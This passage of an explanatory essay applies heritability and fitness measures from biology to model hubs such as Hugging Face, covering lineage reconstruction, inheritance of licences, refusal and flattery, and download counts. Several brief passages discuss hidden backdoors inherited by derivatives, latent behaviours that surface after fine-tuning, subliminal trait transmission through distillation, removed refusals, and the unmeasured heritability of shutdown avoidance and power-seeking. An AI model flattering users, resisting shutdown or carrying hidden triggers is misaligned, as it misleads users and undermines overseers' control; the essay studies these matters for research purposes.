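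Some people also have reasons to misreport a model's lineage. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, consider two kinds of cheating. One is to steal a model, alter it and hide its origin. The other is to claim credit for somebody else's successful model by presenting a close relative of it, such as its grandparent, as its parent. Errors like these won't average out in a large sample. For instance, a developer who has broken the terms of a parent's licence has a motive to leave the parent out, so the record probably understates how often derivatives drop their parents' restrictions.

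### Recovering parentage from the weights

Researchers can often work out a model's parentage without the label by measuring the distance between the weights of every pair of models, then joining the models into the tree with the shortest total length. This works because a fine-tune's weights stay close to its parent's. Suppose a model is 3 units from its parent, and its own fine-tune is 4 units from it. If the two rounds of training changed the weights in unrelated directions, the fine-tune is about 5 units from its grandparent, by Pythagoras's theorem. The shortest tree leaves out that link and uses the links of 3 and 4, which are the true ones.

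Ogawa and colleagues tested this method on 25 small family trees that they had made by fine-tuning three base models, and it found every parent-child link. Distance alone doesn't show which of two linked models is the parent, because it is the same in both directions. Knowing which model is the base is enough to work out the directions. An earlier method, MoTHer, gets the directions from the statistical distribution of the weights instead.

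Ogawa and colleagues' own method is for models whose weights are unavailable. Fine-tuning makes a model assign a higher probability to its training examples, and the model's descendants keep part of this improvement. A model that is one round of training away from its parent should be better than the parent on one task and about the same on the rest. It should be better than its grandparent on two tasks, and better than a sibling on one task but worse on another. The method scores each possible parent by how well it fits the parent-child pattern, then finds the best tree overall. It identified the correct parent for 74 percent of models when the researchers had the actual training examples and 56 percent when they had only similar ones, compared with about one in six for guessing.

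Reconstructing family trees from weights would be much harder on a hub than in the tests that gave the perfect result. Each test tree had only seven or nine models, with none missing and no merges. On a hub, developers may keep intermediate versions private, and a grandchild would then appear to be the child of its nearest published relative. The 1.86 million models in Laufer and colleagues' snapshot also form about 1.7 trillion pairs, although differences in the models' layouts could immediately rule out most of them.

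Shang and colleagues address disputes over whether one particular model descends from another. Their method subtracts the suspected child's weights from the parent's and adds the difference to the random weights from which the parent's training began. The result is a third model that should represent what fine-tuning changed. They then run all three models on test inputs and check whether the parent's knowledge equals the child's plus the third model's. They report reliable results for image classifiers, image generators and language models. However, they prove only that a true child must pass the test, so an unrelated model might pass too. The method also requires the parent's starting weights, which outsiders rarely have.

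Comparing weights can't show which model another was distilled from, because the two may have no weights in common. A trait that had spread by distillation through a dozen model families could therefore look as if it had arisen separately in each.

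## Measuring heritability from parent models to derivatives

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that passes from parent models to their derivatives. It differs between traits, so researchers have to measure it separately for each one.

### The slope of derivative on parent

Take a trait that can be expressed as a number, such as the percentage of dangerous test requests that a model refuses. Plot each parent-derivative pair as a point, with the parent's score along the bottom and the derivative's up the side, and draw the best-fitting straight line. The slope of the line estimates heritability, which biologists write as h²:

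h² = Cov(parent, derivative) / Var(parent)

Var(parent) is the variance of the parents' scores, a measure of how widely they are spread. Suppose four parents refuse 90, 70, 50 and 30 percent of the requests, and their derivatives refuse 75, 65, 55 and 45 percent. Parents that are 20 points apart have derivatives that are 10 points apart, so h² is 0.5.

In animals with two parents, the slope of offspring on one parent is half the heritability, because each parent supplies half the genes. A fine-tune starts with all the weights of its only parent, so the slope is the heritability itself. For a merge, the natural comparison is with its parents' average score.

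Heritability depends on differences between models, so changing the overall level by the same amount for every derivative doesn't affect it. If every derivative in the example refused 20 percentage points less often, the slope would still be 0.5. If every fine-tuner trained refusals down to 5 percent, the slope would be zero. If all the parents refused equally often, the slope couldn't be estimated.

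The breeder's equation uses heritability to predict how far selection will move a population in one generation:

R = h²S

S is the average of the parents that people build on, counting each parent once per derivative, minus the average of the whole population. R is the resulting change in the average in the next generation. Suppose the population refuses 60 percent of requests on average, but the parents people build on refuse 40 percent. Then S is −20 points, R is 0.5 × −20 = −10 points, and the next generation refuses 50 percent on average.

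If w counts derivatives, S equals Cov(w, z) / average w in the simplified Price equation. If offspring inherited the trait unchanged, as that equation assumes, the average would have fallen to 40 percent. The breeder's equation also leaves out any change that fine-tuners make to all derivatives alike. If fine-tuning lowered every model's refusals by another 5 points, the average would fall to 45 percent, but selection would account for only 10 of the 15 points.

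A slope of 0.5 can arise in two ways, with different long-term results. Fine-tuning may erase half of every difference, so that a 20-point gap between two models shrinks to 10 points between their children and 5 between their grandchildren. Or models may inherit a stable tendency in full through their weights, while each model's score also depends on something that isn't inherited, such as its uploader's default instructions. The gap between the grandchildren is then as large as the gap between the children. The slope between models and their grandparents can distinguish the two cases, since it is 0.25 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

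### Practical lessons from HIV

HIV researchers also estimate heritability from a single "parent", the person who infected the patient. The trait is usually the set-point viral load, the fairly stable amount of virus in the blood after the early phase of infection. In *Parent-offspring regression to estimate the heritability of an HIV-1 trait* (2017), Bachmann, Turk and colleagues estimated heritability at 8 to 46 percent in one group of Swiss patients, depending on how they decided who counted as a pair. Pairs with nearly identical viruses gave 32 to 46 percent. Looser criteria included pairs whose viruses had evolved further apart, which lowered the estimate.

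Gaps in a hub's family trees, such as unpublished intermediate versions, would likewise make traits seem less heritable than they are. But strict criteria shrink the sample. They left the HIV researchers with as few as 45 pairs, compared with 380 under the loosest criteria.

Bachmann and colleagues found that mixing up who had infected whom made no difference, but on a hub, mixing up parents and derivatives could matter a lot. In the four-model example, swapping them would change the slope from 0.5 to 2, because the derivatives' scores are closer together than the parents'. Anyone who reconstructs a family tree from weights therefore needs to get the direction of each link right.

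Popular parents are unusual, but this matters less. *High Heritability Is Compatible with the Broad Distribution*, another HIV study, points out that the slope still equals heritability when the donors are selected on the trait. So the estimate would still hold if people preferred to build on models that rarely refuse. Selecting the derivatives on the trait, for instance by studying only "uncensored" ones, would distort it.

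### What Laufer and colleagues measured

The largest study of inheritance on a hub is by Laufer and colleagues. They collected metadata, which are short structured entries for a model's task, licence, languages and so on, and model cards, which are free-form descriptions that about two-thirds of the models have. They treat the metadata as the models' DNA.

To measure family resemblance, they used only fine-tunes, which gave them 191,072 parent-child links. A parent with 500 children has 124,750 pairs of siblings, and the whole dataset has nearly 120 million, so they compared samples of pairs. They applied three measures of similarity to each kind of text:

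- Edit distance counts how many characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other.
- Term frequency compares how often each word or two-word phrase appears.
- Weighted term frequency does the same but gives more weight to rare terms, so two models that share an unusual tag count as more alike than two that share a common one.

They prefer the last measure for metadata, because edit distance depends on irrelevant details such as tag order and the length of a licence's name. All the measures gave broadly the same results. Related models resembled each other less the more generations separated them.

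Surprisingly, siblings were more like each other than like their parent. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern. Imagine a parent with ten tags, each of which has a 20 percent chance of changing in each child. A child shares about eight tags with its parent, but two children share only six or seven. If all the children instead change the same two tags in the same way, each still shares eight with the parent, but they share all ten with one another. Laufer and colleagues conclude that changes are frequent and tend to go in the same direction.

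They then looked at individual traits. The licence changed in 14.98 percent of 320,065 inheritances, or about 48,000 cases. Changes mostly went from restrictive licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, to permissive ones or to "copyleft" licences, which require derivatives to stay open. Some of these changes may break the terms of the original licence. The researchers looked for the ranking of the 20 commonest licences that best fitted the direction of the changes, and 84 percent of the changes followed it. With random changes, only about half would have. (Whether selection is behind this is a separate question.)

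The listed task changed between parent and derivative in 23 percent of cases. Of those changes, 95 percent went in the same direction along a single ordering of tasks, which runs roughly from extracting features of text or sound, through generating and translating text, to classification. Derivatives listed fewer languages than their parents and shifted towards English. A derivative's model card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 percent of derivatives had cards with wording that indicates automatically generated text.

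Although 85 percent of derivatives keep their parent's licence, the heritability of licences is lower than 0.85 because some parents and derivatives would match by chance. If 80 percent of all models had one licence and 20 percent another, random pairs would agree 68 percent of the time. Agreement of 85 percent would then be about halfway from chance to perfect inheritance, and the slope would be about 0.53.

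A more serious limitation is that the study measured metadata and model cards, not weights or behaviour. An uploader can change the listed licence without changing the model, and a fine-tune can have the same tags as its parent but behave very differently. Measured heritability also depends on which descriptions are compared. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that derivatives keep 98.2 percent of the entries in their parents' configuration files and 88.4 percent of their tags. The first figure is high partly because this paper checked only whether a setting was present, not whether it had the same value. But *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) found a median similarity of only 0.13 to 0.22 between the descriptive texts of parents and derivatives, where 1 would mean that they used the same terms in the same proportions.

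### How shared datasets and tools mimic heredity

Parents and derivatives can also be alike because people treat them alike. If the same program writes both model cards, the cards will match even if the derivative inherited nothing from its parent. A developer who publishes a model and then a derivative of it may train both on a favourite dataset. People who want a Portuguese chatbot may choose a parent that is already good at Portuguese and then train it on Portuguese text, so it is hard to tell whether the derivative's skill came from the parent or the added training.

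A related problem arises with HIV. *Immuno-epidemiological Modeling of HIV-1 Predicts High Heritability of the Set-Point Virus Load* describes simulations in which the slope overestimated heritability because the virus a person passed on depended on conditions in that person's body.

A small example shows how misleading this can be. The table gives the percentage of dangerous requests that derivatives of two base models refuse after training on one of two datasets:

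| | Dataset X | Dataset Y |
|---|---|---|
| Base A | 80 | 50 |
| Base B | 60 | 30 |

With either dataset, derivatives of A refuse 20 points more than derivatives of B. Now suppose that everyone who uses A trains it on X, and everyone who uses B trains it on Y. The hub then contains only derivatives of A that score 80 and derivatives of B that score 30, so the gap appears to be 50 points. If people instead trained A on Y and B on X, A's derivatives would score 50 and B's would score 60, and B's family would seem to refuse more.

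### A crossed design

The solution is to fill in the whole table by training every base model on every dataset. Each combination needs several runs with different random seeds, which determine such things as the order of the training examples. The researcher can then divide the variance in the derivatives' scores into four parts:

total variance = base + dataset + interaction + chance

The interaction is the part that depends on the combination of base model and dataset, as when a dataset lowers refusals in one base model but not in another. Chance is the variation between runs that differ only in their random seed.

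The overall average in the table is 55. The averages for the two bases are 10 points above and below it, which gives a variance of 10² = 100. The averages for the datasets are 15 points above and below it, which gives 225. There is no interaction, because A leads B by the same amount on both datasets. If each combination had two runs, one 5 points above its average and one 5 points below, chance would add 25. The total would then be 350, with 29 percent from the base, 64 percent from the dataset and 7 percent from chance.

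The 29 percent of the variance due to the base model is the counterpart of heritability, but it applies only to these models and datasets. It would shrink if the datasets were more varied and grow if the bases were. An estimate of heritability on a model hub would require choosing bases and datasets roughly in proportion to their actual use.

A crossed experiment can be inexpensive if the models are small. *Assert, don't describe* (2026), which studied how the wording of training texts affects models' reasoning about animal welfare, trained two base models on 20 small datasets with five seeds each, for a total of 200 fine-tunes.

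The idea also applies to models already on a hub, where a statistical model can estimate the effects of family, dataset, software and uploader together. Bachmann and colleagues used this kind of statistical model to adjust for patients' sex, age, ethnicity, route of infection and treatment centre, which changed their estimates by no more than about 2 percentage points. But no adjustment can separate the effects of a base and a dataset that always occur together.

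Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran the closest existing experiment in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets with three seeds, and tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, including the framing effect, where a treatment sounds better with a "90% survival rate" than with a "10% mortality rate". They checked whether models with similar biases shared a base or a dataset, using a score that is 1 for perfectly separate groups and near 0 for no grouping. The score was 0.104 for grouping by base, 0.028 by dataset and 0.014 at random.

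The base therefore mattered more than the dataset, but it left much of the variation unexplained, since 0.104 is still weak grouping. The two bases differ in architecture as well as training data. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in models that other people made from Llama 2 and Mistral, which makes the result more convincing.

Their data also show how the simple slope can miss inheritance. On one test of whether believable conclusions sway a model's judgement of an argument, the two base models scored almost the same, 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Their original fine-tunes scored −0.32 and 0.50. After the researchers swapped the datasets, most OLMo derivatives still leaned one way and most T5 derivatives the other, so the base models evidently passed on a tendency they hardly showed.

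### Does behaviour survive fine-tuning?

Much of what a model has learned survives in its derivatives. *Inherited Weights* (2026) argues that a derivative usually keeps its base model's knowledge, cultural assumptions and tokenizer, as well as memorised training data and sometimes hidden backdoors. Shared mistakes can be good evidence of descent. Unrelated models often give the same right answer simply because it is right, so *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) looks at whether models give the same wrong answers. Derivatives also inherit weaknesses. Ogawa and colleagues cite a finding that adversarial prompts designed for a base model work better on its fine-tunes than prompts designed for unrelated models.

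Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, gave unfinished sentences to 455 language models from Hugging Face and compared the next words across generations. Models resembled their parents most, their grandparents less, and unrelated models least. The exact choice of word changed faster than the meaning. This fits the idea that each round of fine-tuning erases part of the difference between families, although a general resemblance doesn't show how heritable any particular trait is.

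Safety behaviour seems easier to change. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested seven public derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model trained to follow instructions. On harmful requests, the derivatives ranged from 14 points less safe than their parent to 6 points safer, with an average loss of about 3 points. On requests for help with cyberattacks, they ranged from 30 points worse to 16 points better. One derivative, whose maker had tried to remove its refusals, was only about 2 points less safe than the parent on harmful requests, so a maker's label for a model is a poor substitute for testing it.

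The researchers chose these models by hand for their variety, so the averages may not hold for the hub as a whole. Because all seven have the same parent, they show how much variation fine-tuning can introduce but can't be used to estimate a slope. Some of that variation is probably due to chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that harmfulness varied even among five models fine-tuned in a similar way on the same dataset.

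Flattery could enter a model family after the base model and pass to later derivatives. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that most base models rarely give in to cues such as a user's stated opinion, and that the tendency to do so comes largely from the later training meant to make models helpful and safe. Many developers start from a model that has already had this training. Two of the three models with the most derivatives in Qiu and colleagues' collection were instruction-tuned versions.

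A trait can even be hidden in the parent and appear in the derivative. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) trained a Qwen model on documents that linked two behaviours. The second behaviour stayed mostly hidden until the model was fine-tuned to show the first. Fine-tuning on other behaviours did not clearly have this effect. Someone who tested only the parent would think the second behaviour was new in the derivative.

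### Merging and distillation

There is less evidence on merges. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict how 2,934 models from Hugging Face, including merges, would score on six benchmarks. Accounting for family relationships raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores by up to 7 to 10 percentage points. Related models therefore tend to have similar abilities, but this result covers fine-tunes and merges together, so inheritance could be weaker in merges alone.

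Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in distillation, a student model can learn traits that the teacher's answers don't seem to contain, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved cats, asked it to continue lists of numbers, and removed any answer that contained anything but numbers. A student trained on the remaining lists became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. If this happened widely, developers could spread a trait through a dataset without being able to notice it there.

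The effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depends on the width of the adapter used to train the student. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4 percent of answers with an adapter of width 32, but in 10.3 percent with width 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the student's weights.

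It also depended on the student's standing instructions. With width 32, the figure fell from 50.4 to 12.9 percent when the researchers left out the two-sentence default text telling the model that it was Qwen. The effect could still matter on a hub, where adapters are common and many users keep the default instructions. But a preference that mostly disappears without those instructions is unlikely to last through a long lineage.

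### Which traits are heritable enough

No fixed level of heritability is "enough", because a large advantage can make up for poor inheritance. Consider a rare trait that a model either has or lacks. On average, a model with the trait leaves w times as many derivatives as a model without it, and a share k of those derivatives keep the trait. If no other derivatives acquire it, the trait spreads when w × k is greater than 1. Models with the trait must therefore leave about 18 percent more derivatives than the others if 85 percent of their derivatives keep it, and more than twice as many if only half do.

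A base model's knowledge, factual errors and general habits of expression probably pass this test with a modest advantage. Licences and tasks probably do too, judging only by their labels. Cognitive biases may also pass, because they depend more on the base model than on the dataset, but nobody has measured what share of derivatives keep them. Bespoke documentation seems unlikely to pass.

The heritability of refusal and flattery is harder to judge. A single round of training can considerably change how often a model refuses or flatters, but models made from a parent that does so often may still do it more than models made from a parent that doesn't. Only a comparison across many parents would show whether this is true.

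None of these experiments measured the heritability of avoiding shutdown or seeking power. To measure it, researchers would need parent models that differ in those traits on the same test, and several derivatives of each parent, trained on the same datasets. They would also need to test a second generation to find out whether further fine-tuning erases any differences that remain in the first.

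## Measuring fitness: derivatives, downloads and use

In the breeder's equation, differences in fitness enter through S, so any error in measuring fitness carries over to the predicted change in a trait. A hub offers four public or partly public measures, and a fifth that researchers would like to have:

| Measure | What it counts | Main distortions | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | Published models made directly from this one | Missing or false parent labels, the model's age | To study selection on traits that derivatives inherit |
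| Descendants | Derivatives, their derivatives, and so on | One missing label can remove a whole branch | To see which lineages and traits last |
| Downloads | Requests for certain files | Automated and repeated requests, reuploaded copies | To estimate how widely copies spread |
| Likes | Clicks by logged-in users | Fame, novelty, an attractive page | To measure approval |
| Running instances | Copies in use | No public count exists | To estimate how many people a model's behaviour affects |

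### Derivatives and later descendants

The accuracy of a derivative count depends on the hub's parent labels. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, searched both tags and model names for fine-tunes and still expected to miss some. Reuploads cause a different error, because derivatives of a reposted copy are not counted toward the original model.

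The number of fine-tunes a model has also depends on its age. Bhandari and colleagues found that IBM's models attracted hardly any fine-tunes at first but considerably more some months later. Researchers should therefore compare models at the same age, and not too soon after release.

The number of direct derivatives can be a poor guide to how many descendants a model will have in the long run. Granite 3.1 has only 18 direct derivatives but 146 descendants. A base model with 30 quantized versions would have more direct derivatives, but those versions would probably have no offspring. Biologists sometimes look beyond the next generation for a similar reason. The philosopher Sober (2019) notes in *Fitness and the Twins* that biologists count grandoffspring in the theory of sex ratios, because a parent's mix of sons and daughters can affect how many grandchildren she has even if it doesn't affect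 how many children she has.

Counting every descendant means that a model is counted once for each of its ancestors. More than half of Granite's later derivatives also descend from a single fine-tune, so adding the base model's total to the fine-tune's would count them twice. Counting two generations is a reasonable compromise for a study of selection on a trait. It shows whether the trait's carriers go on reproducing, and it requires fewer correct labels than counting a longer lineage.

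### Downloads, likes and running instances

A download recorded on Hugging Face need not be a copy of the model. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts requests for a particular file, by default a small settings file. The count includes requests that check the file's details without fetching it, so a program that checks for updates could raise the count without copying any weights. For GGUF, a format often used for quantized models, every file counts, so someone who downloads a whole collection of files registers several downloads. Hugging Face also tells publishers that their download figures include repeat downloads by the same user.

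Automated downloads can make an old model look as if it is still popular. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, which automatically downloads Meta's small OPT-125M model whenever vLLM's developers test new code.

Even total download counts are unstable. A thread on Hugging Face's forum, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), reports that the "all-time" count for Qwen3.5-4B fell from 19.7 million to 18.0 million over five days in June. The count for DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell by 10.4 percent. Hugging Face's staff replied that they knew about the problem and were working on it.

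Longpre and colleagues had access to the site's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025, so they could count each user at most once a day. They dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, leaving 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. For many comparisons they also ignored downloads more than a year after a model's release, because many of these came from old software. Reuploads can get round that filter. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, appears twice among the most downloaded models released in the year to August 2025, once under a name ending in "archive".

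The same study shows how downloads divide among kinds of derivative. It examined 2,875 leading models, which together had about half of all downloads, and found these shares:

| Kind of model | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Made with adapters or similar methods | 6.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Merged | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

A model can belong to more than one of these groups. The growth of quantized models is striking because they so rarely have derivatives.

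A researcher also has to decide which model to credit for these copies, since downloading a quantized model spreads most of its parent's traits. Including downloads of its most popular quantized version would raise DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017's count on the October list from 117,000 to nearly 1.5 million. Longpre and colleagues credit the base model in some of their analysis. That is the better choice for studying a trait of the base model, but a study of how well a quantization method spreads should credit the quantized version.

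Likes count neither copies nor derivatives, so they don't measure fitness, though they may help predict it. People can like a model for its novelty or documentation without ever running it. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.36 between models' rankings by likes and by downloads. Quantized versions made up 14.7 percent of the most-liked 10 percent of models but 31.1 percent of the least-liked 80 percent. There was almost no such difference when models were ranked by downloads. People probably download a quantized version because it runs on their computer but give their likes to the original.

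The number of running instances would be the best measure of a model's influence. Download counts don't capture this, because one download may sit unused while another may supply a company that runs thousands of instances and never contacts the hub again. Longpre and colleagues considered using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, but decided that its range of users and models was too limited. Even a complete count of instances would measure how much a model is used, not how well it reproduces.

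### The same models in opposite orders

Sayed and Schuldt (2025), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, recorded the most downloaded and most liked text-generating models on Hugging Face on September 30, 2025. The downloads cover 30 days. Three of the models come out in exactly opposite orders:

| Model | Weights | Downloads | Likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.125 billion | 8,105,841 | 218 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 7,192,139 | 4,689 |
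| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 2,120,284 | 6,332 |

The choice of measure can reverse the apparent direction of selection. The average size of the three models is 5.4 billion weights. If each model counts in proportion to its downloads, the average falls to 4.3 billion, so S is about −1 billion and small models seem to have the advantage. If each counts in proportion to its likes, the average rises to 7.8 billion and S is about +2.5 billion.

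Three models can't show whether selection favors larger or smaller models. But a larger sample could mislead in the same way if automated software mostly downloaded small models, which it may well do because testing with them takes little compute. OPT-125M's popularity isn't wholly artificial, however, since it was also among the 50 models with the most fine-tunes in Bhandari and colleagues' data.

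### Actual success and expected success

All these measures record what happened, whereas biologists generally use "fitness" to mean what was likely to happen. The difference matters because of an old complaint that Darwinism is circular. If "the fittest" means those that leave the most offspring, then "the fittest leave the most offspring" is true by definition, so no observation could contradict it and it explains nothing.

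The standard example of the difference comes from the philosopher Michael Scriven, who in 1959 imagined identical twins in the same environment. In a common version, lightning kills one before it can reproduce, and the other has offspring. It seems odd to say that the survivor was fitter, since only their luck differed.

In 1979, Susan Mills and John Beatty built on this idea by proposing that fitness is a propensity, a tendency that an organism has because of its characteristics and surroundings, whether or not the likely outcome happens. A fair coin has a propensity of one half to land heads even if it lands tails ten times in a row. Fitness is roughly an organism's expected number of offspring. A fitter organism may still have fewer offspring than a less fit one, so greater fitness is not just another name for success and may explain it.

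Fitness depends on the expected number of derivatives and also, as Sober points out, on variation in success. If every model of one kind leaves two derivatives in each generation, their number quadruples in two generations. Models of another kind that leave three derivatives in one generation and one in the next also average two, but their number only triples.

The propensity account defines fitness but doesn't explain how to measure it. Sober argues that the fitness of a single organism is almost always unknowable in practice because it lives only once, just as one toss is too few to estimate a coin's tendency to land heads. The fitness of a trait is much easier to estimate because many organisms share it. Similarly, tossing a thousand different coins once each gives a good estimate of their average tendency to land heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that giving traits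 priority over individuals is disputed, because biologists sometimes estimate the fitness of traits by studying individuals.

On a hub, Sober's advice means comparing many models that refuse dangerous requests with many that don't, rather than asking why one particular model did so well. To avoid circularity, a researcher could estimate the trait's advantage from one year's uploads and then test whether it predicts which of the next year's uploads have more derivatives.

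### A growth curve from citation research

Bhandari and colleagues tried to measure the fitness of individual models. They borrowed an equation that Dashun Wang and colleagues had published in 2013 to describe how scientific papers gather citations, and applied it to the number of fine-tunes a base model has t months after its release:

number of fine-tunes = exp(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)) − 1

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. The parameter μ determines how soon interest peaks, and σ determines how slowly it fades. The remaining parameter, λ, is called relative fitness. As Φ approaches 1, the number of fine-tunes approaches exp(λ) − 1, so a model with λ = 5 ends up with about 147 fine-tunes and one with λ = 6 with about 402.

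The equation also assumes that the more fine-tunes a model has, the faster it gains new ones. Differentiating it shows that new fine-tunes arrive in proportion to λ, to the number the model already has plus one, and to a factor that depends on its age. λ therefore represents whatever makes a model attract more fine-tunes than others of the same age and popularity, which could equally be the quality of its weights or its maker's name.

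Because λ is estimated from the number of fine-tunes a model had, it can't explain that number. Saying that a model had many fine-tunes because its λ was high would be circular, like saying "the fittest survive" when "fittest" just means those that survive. A λ estimated from a model's first few months could still be informative if it correctly predicted how many fine-tunes came later.

Bhandari and colleagues report that the curve fits most models well, but it did badly on the models with the most fine-tunes, which matter most. Among the top 50, the fit failed for ten, including several versions of Llama 3, and another ten got values of λ above 30,000. Even the lowest of these, for Qwen2-0.5B, implies an eventual number of fine-tunes with nearly 14,000 digits. More ordinary values can also give absurd results. The figures for Qwen1.5-0.5B imply more than 6 million fine-tunes in its first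 year, about twice the total number of models Hugging Face listed in October 2026.

The one forecast they give in detail also looks far too high. They predicted from 20 days of data that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days of its release. Longpre and colleagues' figures imply that it had no more than about 62 million by August 2025, roughly seven months after release. Their count leaves out repeat downloads on the same day, but that is unlikely to explain a twentyfold gap. Values of λ are therefore not yet a usable measure of fitness.

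The raw counts behind the curve are more useful, because they show how unequal success is. Of 4,121 models, 52 (1.26 percent) accounted for 80 percent of all fine-tunes. Downloads were even more concentrated, with 249 of 714,018 models (0.035 percent) accounting for 80 percent. Chance can therefore have a large effect on the average for a trait, which can depend on whether one or two of the most popular models happen to have it.

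### What popular models have in common

Wu and colleagues looked for features that distinguish popular models from unpopular ones. They started with all 2.67 million public models on Hugging Face in February 2026 and removed those that were less than 180 days old, were smaller than 300 mebibytes or had fewer than two likes, which left 66,909. They then compared the top tenth with the bottom four-fifths on 31 features, ranking the models once by downloads and once by likes.

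Popular and unpopular models differed noticeably in their documentation. When popularity was measured by downloads, the median page for a popular model had 451 words, compared with 234 for an unpopular one. The figures for likes were similar. Popular models' pages also had more code examples and more links to research papers and to GitHub, a site for sharing software. Most of the differences were small, however. When models were compared by downloads, 28 of the 31 features differed by more than chance would explain, but only 13 differed by enough to count even as a small effect.

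Given one popular and one unpopular model, a program trained on these features together would rank the popular one higher about 86 percent of the time, without any information about how well the models worked. It did considerably worse when it was trained on models from one type of maker, such as companies, and tested on models from another, such as universities.

None of this shows that a longer page makes a model popular. Well-known laboratories have both staff to write documentation and a large audience. Makers may also improve a page after its model becomes popular. Wu and colleagues don't claim a causal effect and acknowledge that they didn't control for makers' reputations.

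### How much of its success a model owes to itself

Godfrey-Smith's test measures how much differences in reproduction depend on the individuals' intrinsic character. A model's weights are intrinsic, but its maker's fame, its release date and its place in search results are not, so success that comes from them doesn't reflect the model's intrinsic character. The model's page is a borderline case, because it is distributed with the files but anyone can rewrite it without changing how the model behaves.

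*Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It tested more than 2,000 models from four families (two sizes of Qwen2.5, plus Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). Models in the same family cost the same to run, so users could not save money by choosing a worse one. A model counted as a "hidden gem" if it was outside the top 1 percent of its family by downloads, in the top 1 percent by test score, and better than every popular model in the family.

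All four families contained gems, rarely downloaded models that outperformed the popular ones. On a test of school mathematics, one Llama gem scored 96.0 percent, while the best popular version scored 83.2. In the Mistral family, the corresponding scores were 80.7 and 40.6. More than 90 percent of the gems had no documentation of the results that set them apart, so users had little chance of finding them. In the smaller Qwen family, the two official versions alone had over 80 percent of the downloads.

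This is good evidence that the best models are often not the most popular, but it doesn't show that quality is irrelevant. The best official Llama model scored 71.3 percent across all the tests, while the family's fine-tunes averaged about 60 percent. The other three families showed similar or larger gaps. People who default to the official model therefore get a model that is much better than average, though not the best available.

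Some of the gems' advantages are also doubtful. Picking the top scorer out of hundreds favours models that did well by chance, so the smallest gains, such as 0.8 points for the larger Qwen family, may not be real. Some fine-tunes may have seen the test questions during training, a problem that Sayed and Schuldt discuss. And a model that excels at school mathematics may be a poor starting point for a Portuguese chatbot.

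Scriven's twins suggest a cleaner test, which is to upload identical files from a famous account and an unknown one, with the same page and on the same day, and count the derivatives of each. Any difference too large to be chance would be due to the name. Existing reuploads are a rougher version of this experiment. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had 2.4 percent of downloads under one of its new names and 1.1 percent under the other, but the two uploads probably differed in more than their names.

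Sober observes that whether the twins were equally fit depends on what counts as the same environment, because even standing a step to one side might change the chance of being struck. Similarly, we can call the two uploads equally fit but unequally lucky, or say that a famous account is a better environment. For a study of selection on traits, this choice of description matters less than whether derivatives inherit the cause of success. An outside developer's fine-tune of a Qwen model inherits the weights but not Alibaba's account, followers or launch publicity.

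Ignoring the maker's fame can make a trait appear to bring more derivatives when it has no effect. Suppose that models from famous makers average 100 derivatives and models from unknown makers average 4, whether or not they flatter their users. If half of the flattering models come from famous makers, flattering models average 52 derivatives. If only a tenth of the non-flattering models come from famous makers, non-flattering models average 13.6. Flattery then appears to bring nearly four times as many derivatives, although it has no effect. Comparing models from the same maker, released at about the same time and with similar pages, would remove this false advantage.

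## Separating selection from chance, popularity and directional change

A trait can become more common on a model hub without increasing the number of derivatives a model has. The full Price equation separates the changes that fine-tuners make from differences in how many derivatives models have, but accounting for chance and popularity requires further checks.

### The full Price equation

The version of the Price equation given earlier holds only if derivatives inherit a trait unchanged. The full version adds a term for the differences between parents and derivatives:

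Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

Here z is a parent's value of the trait, w is its number of derivatives, and Δz is how far its derivatives differ from it on average. A bar or an E means an average over all the parents. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) calls the covariance term "selection" and the other term "transmission". The average trait value changes because parents with more of the trait leave more (or fewer) derivatives, and because derivatives differ from their parents.

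The equation above follows from the definition of covariance. A parent leaves w derivatives with an average value of z + Δz, so the average over all derivatives is E(wz) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄. The change is this average minus the parents' average, z̄. Since E(wz) / w̄ − z̄ equals (E(wz) − w̄z̄) / w̄, and E(wz) − w̄z̄ is Cov(w, z) by definition, the change is Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄.

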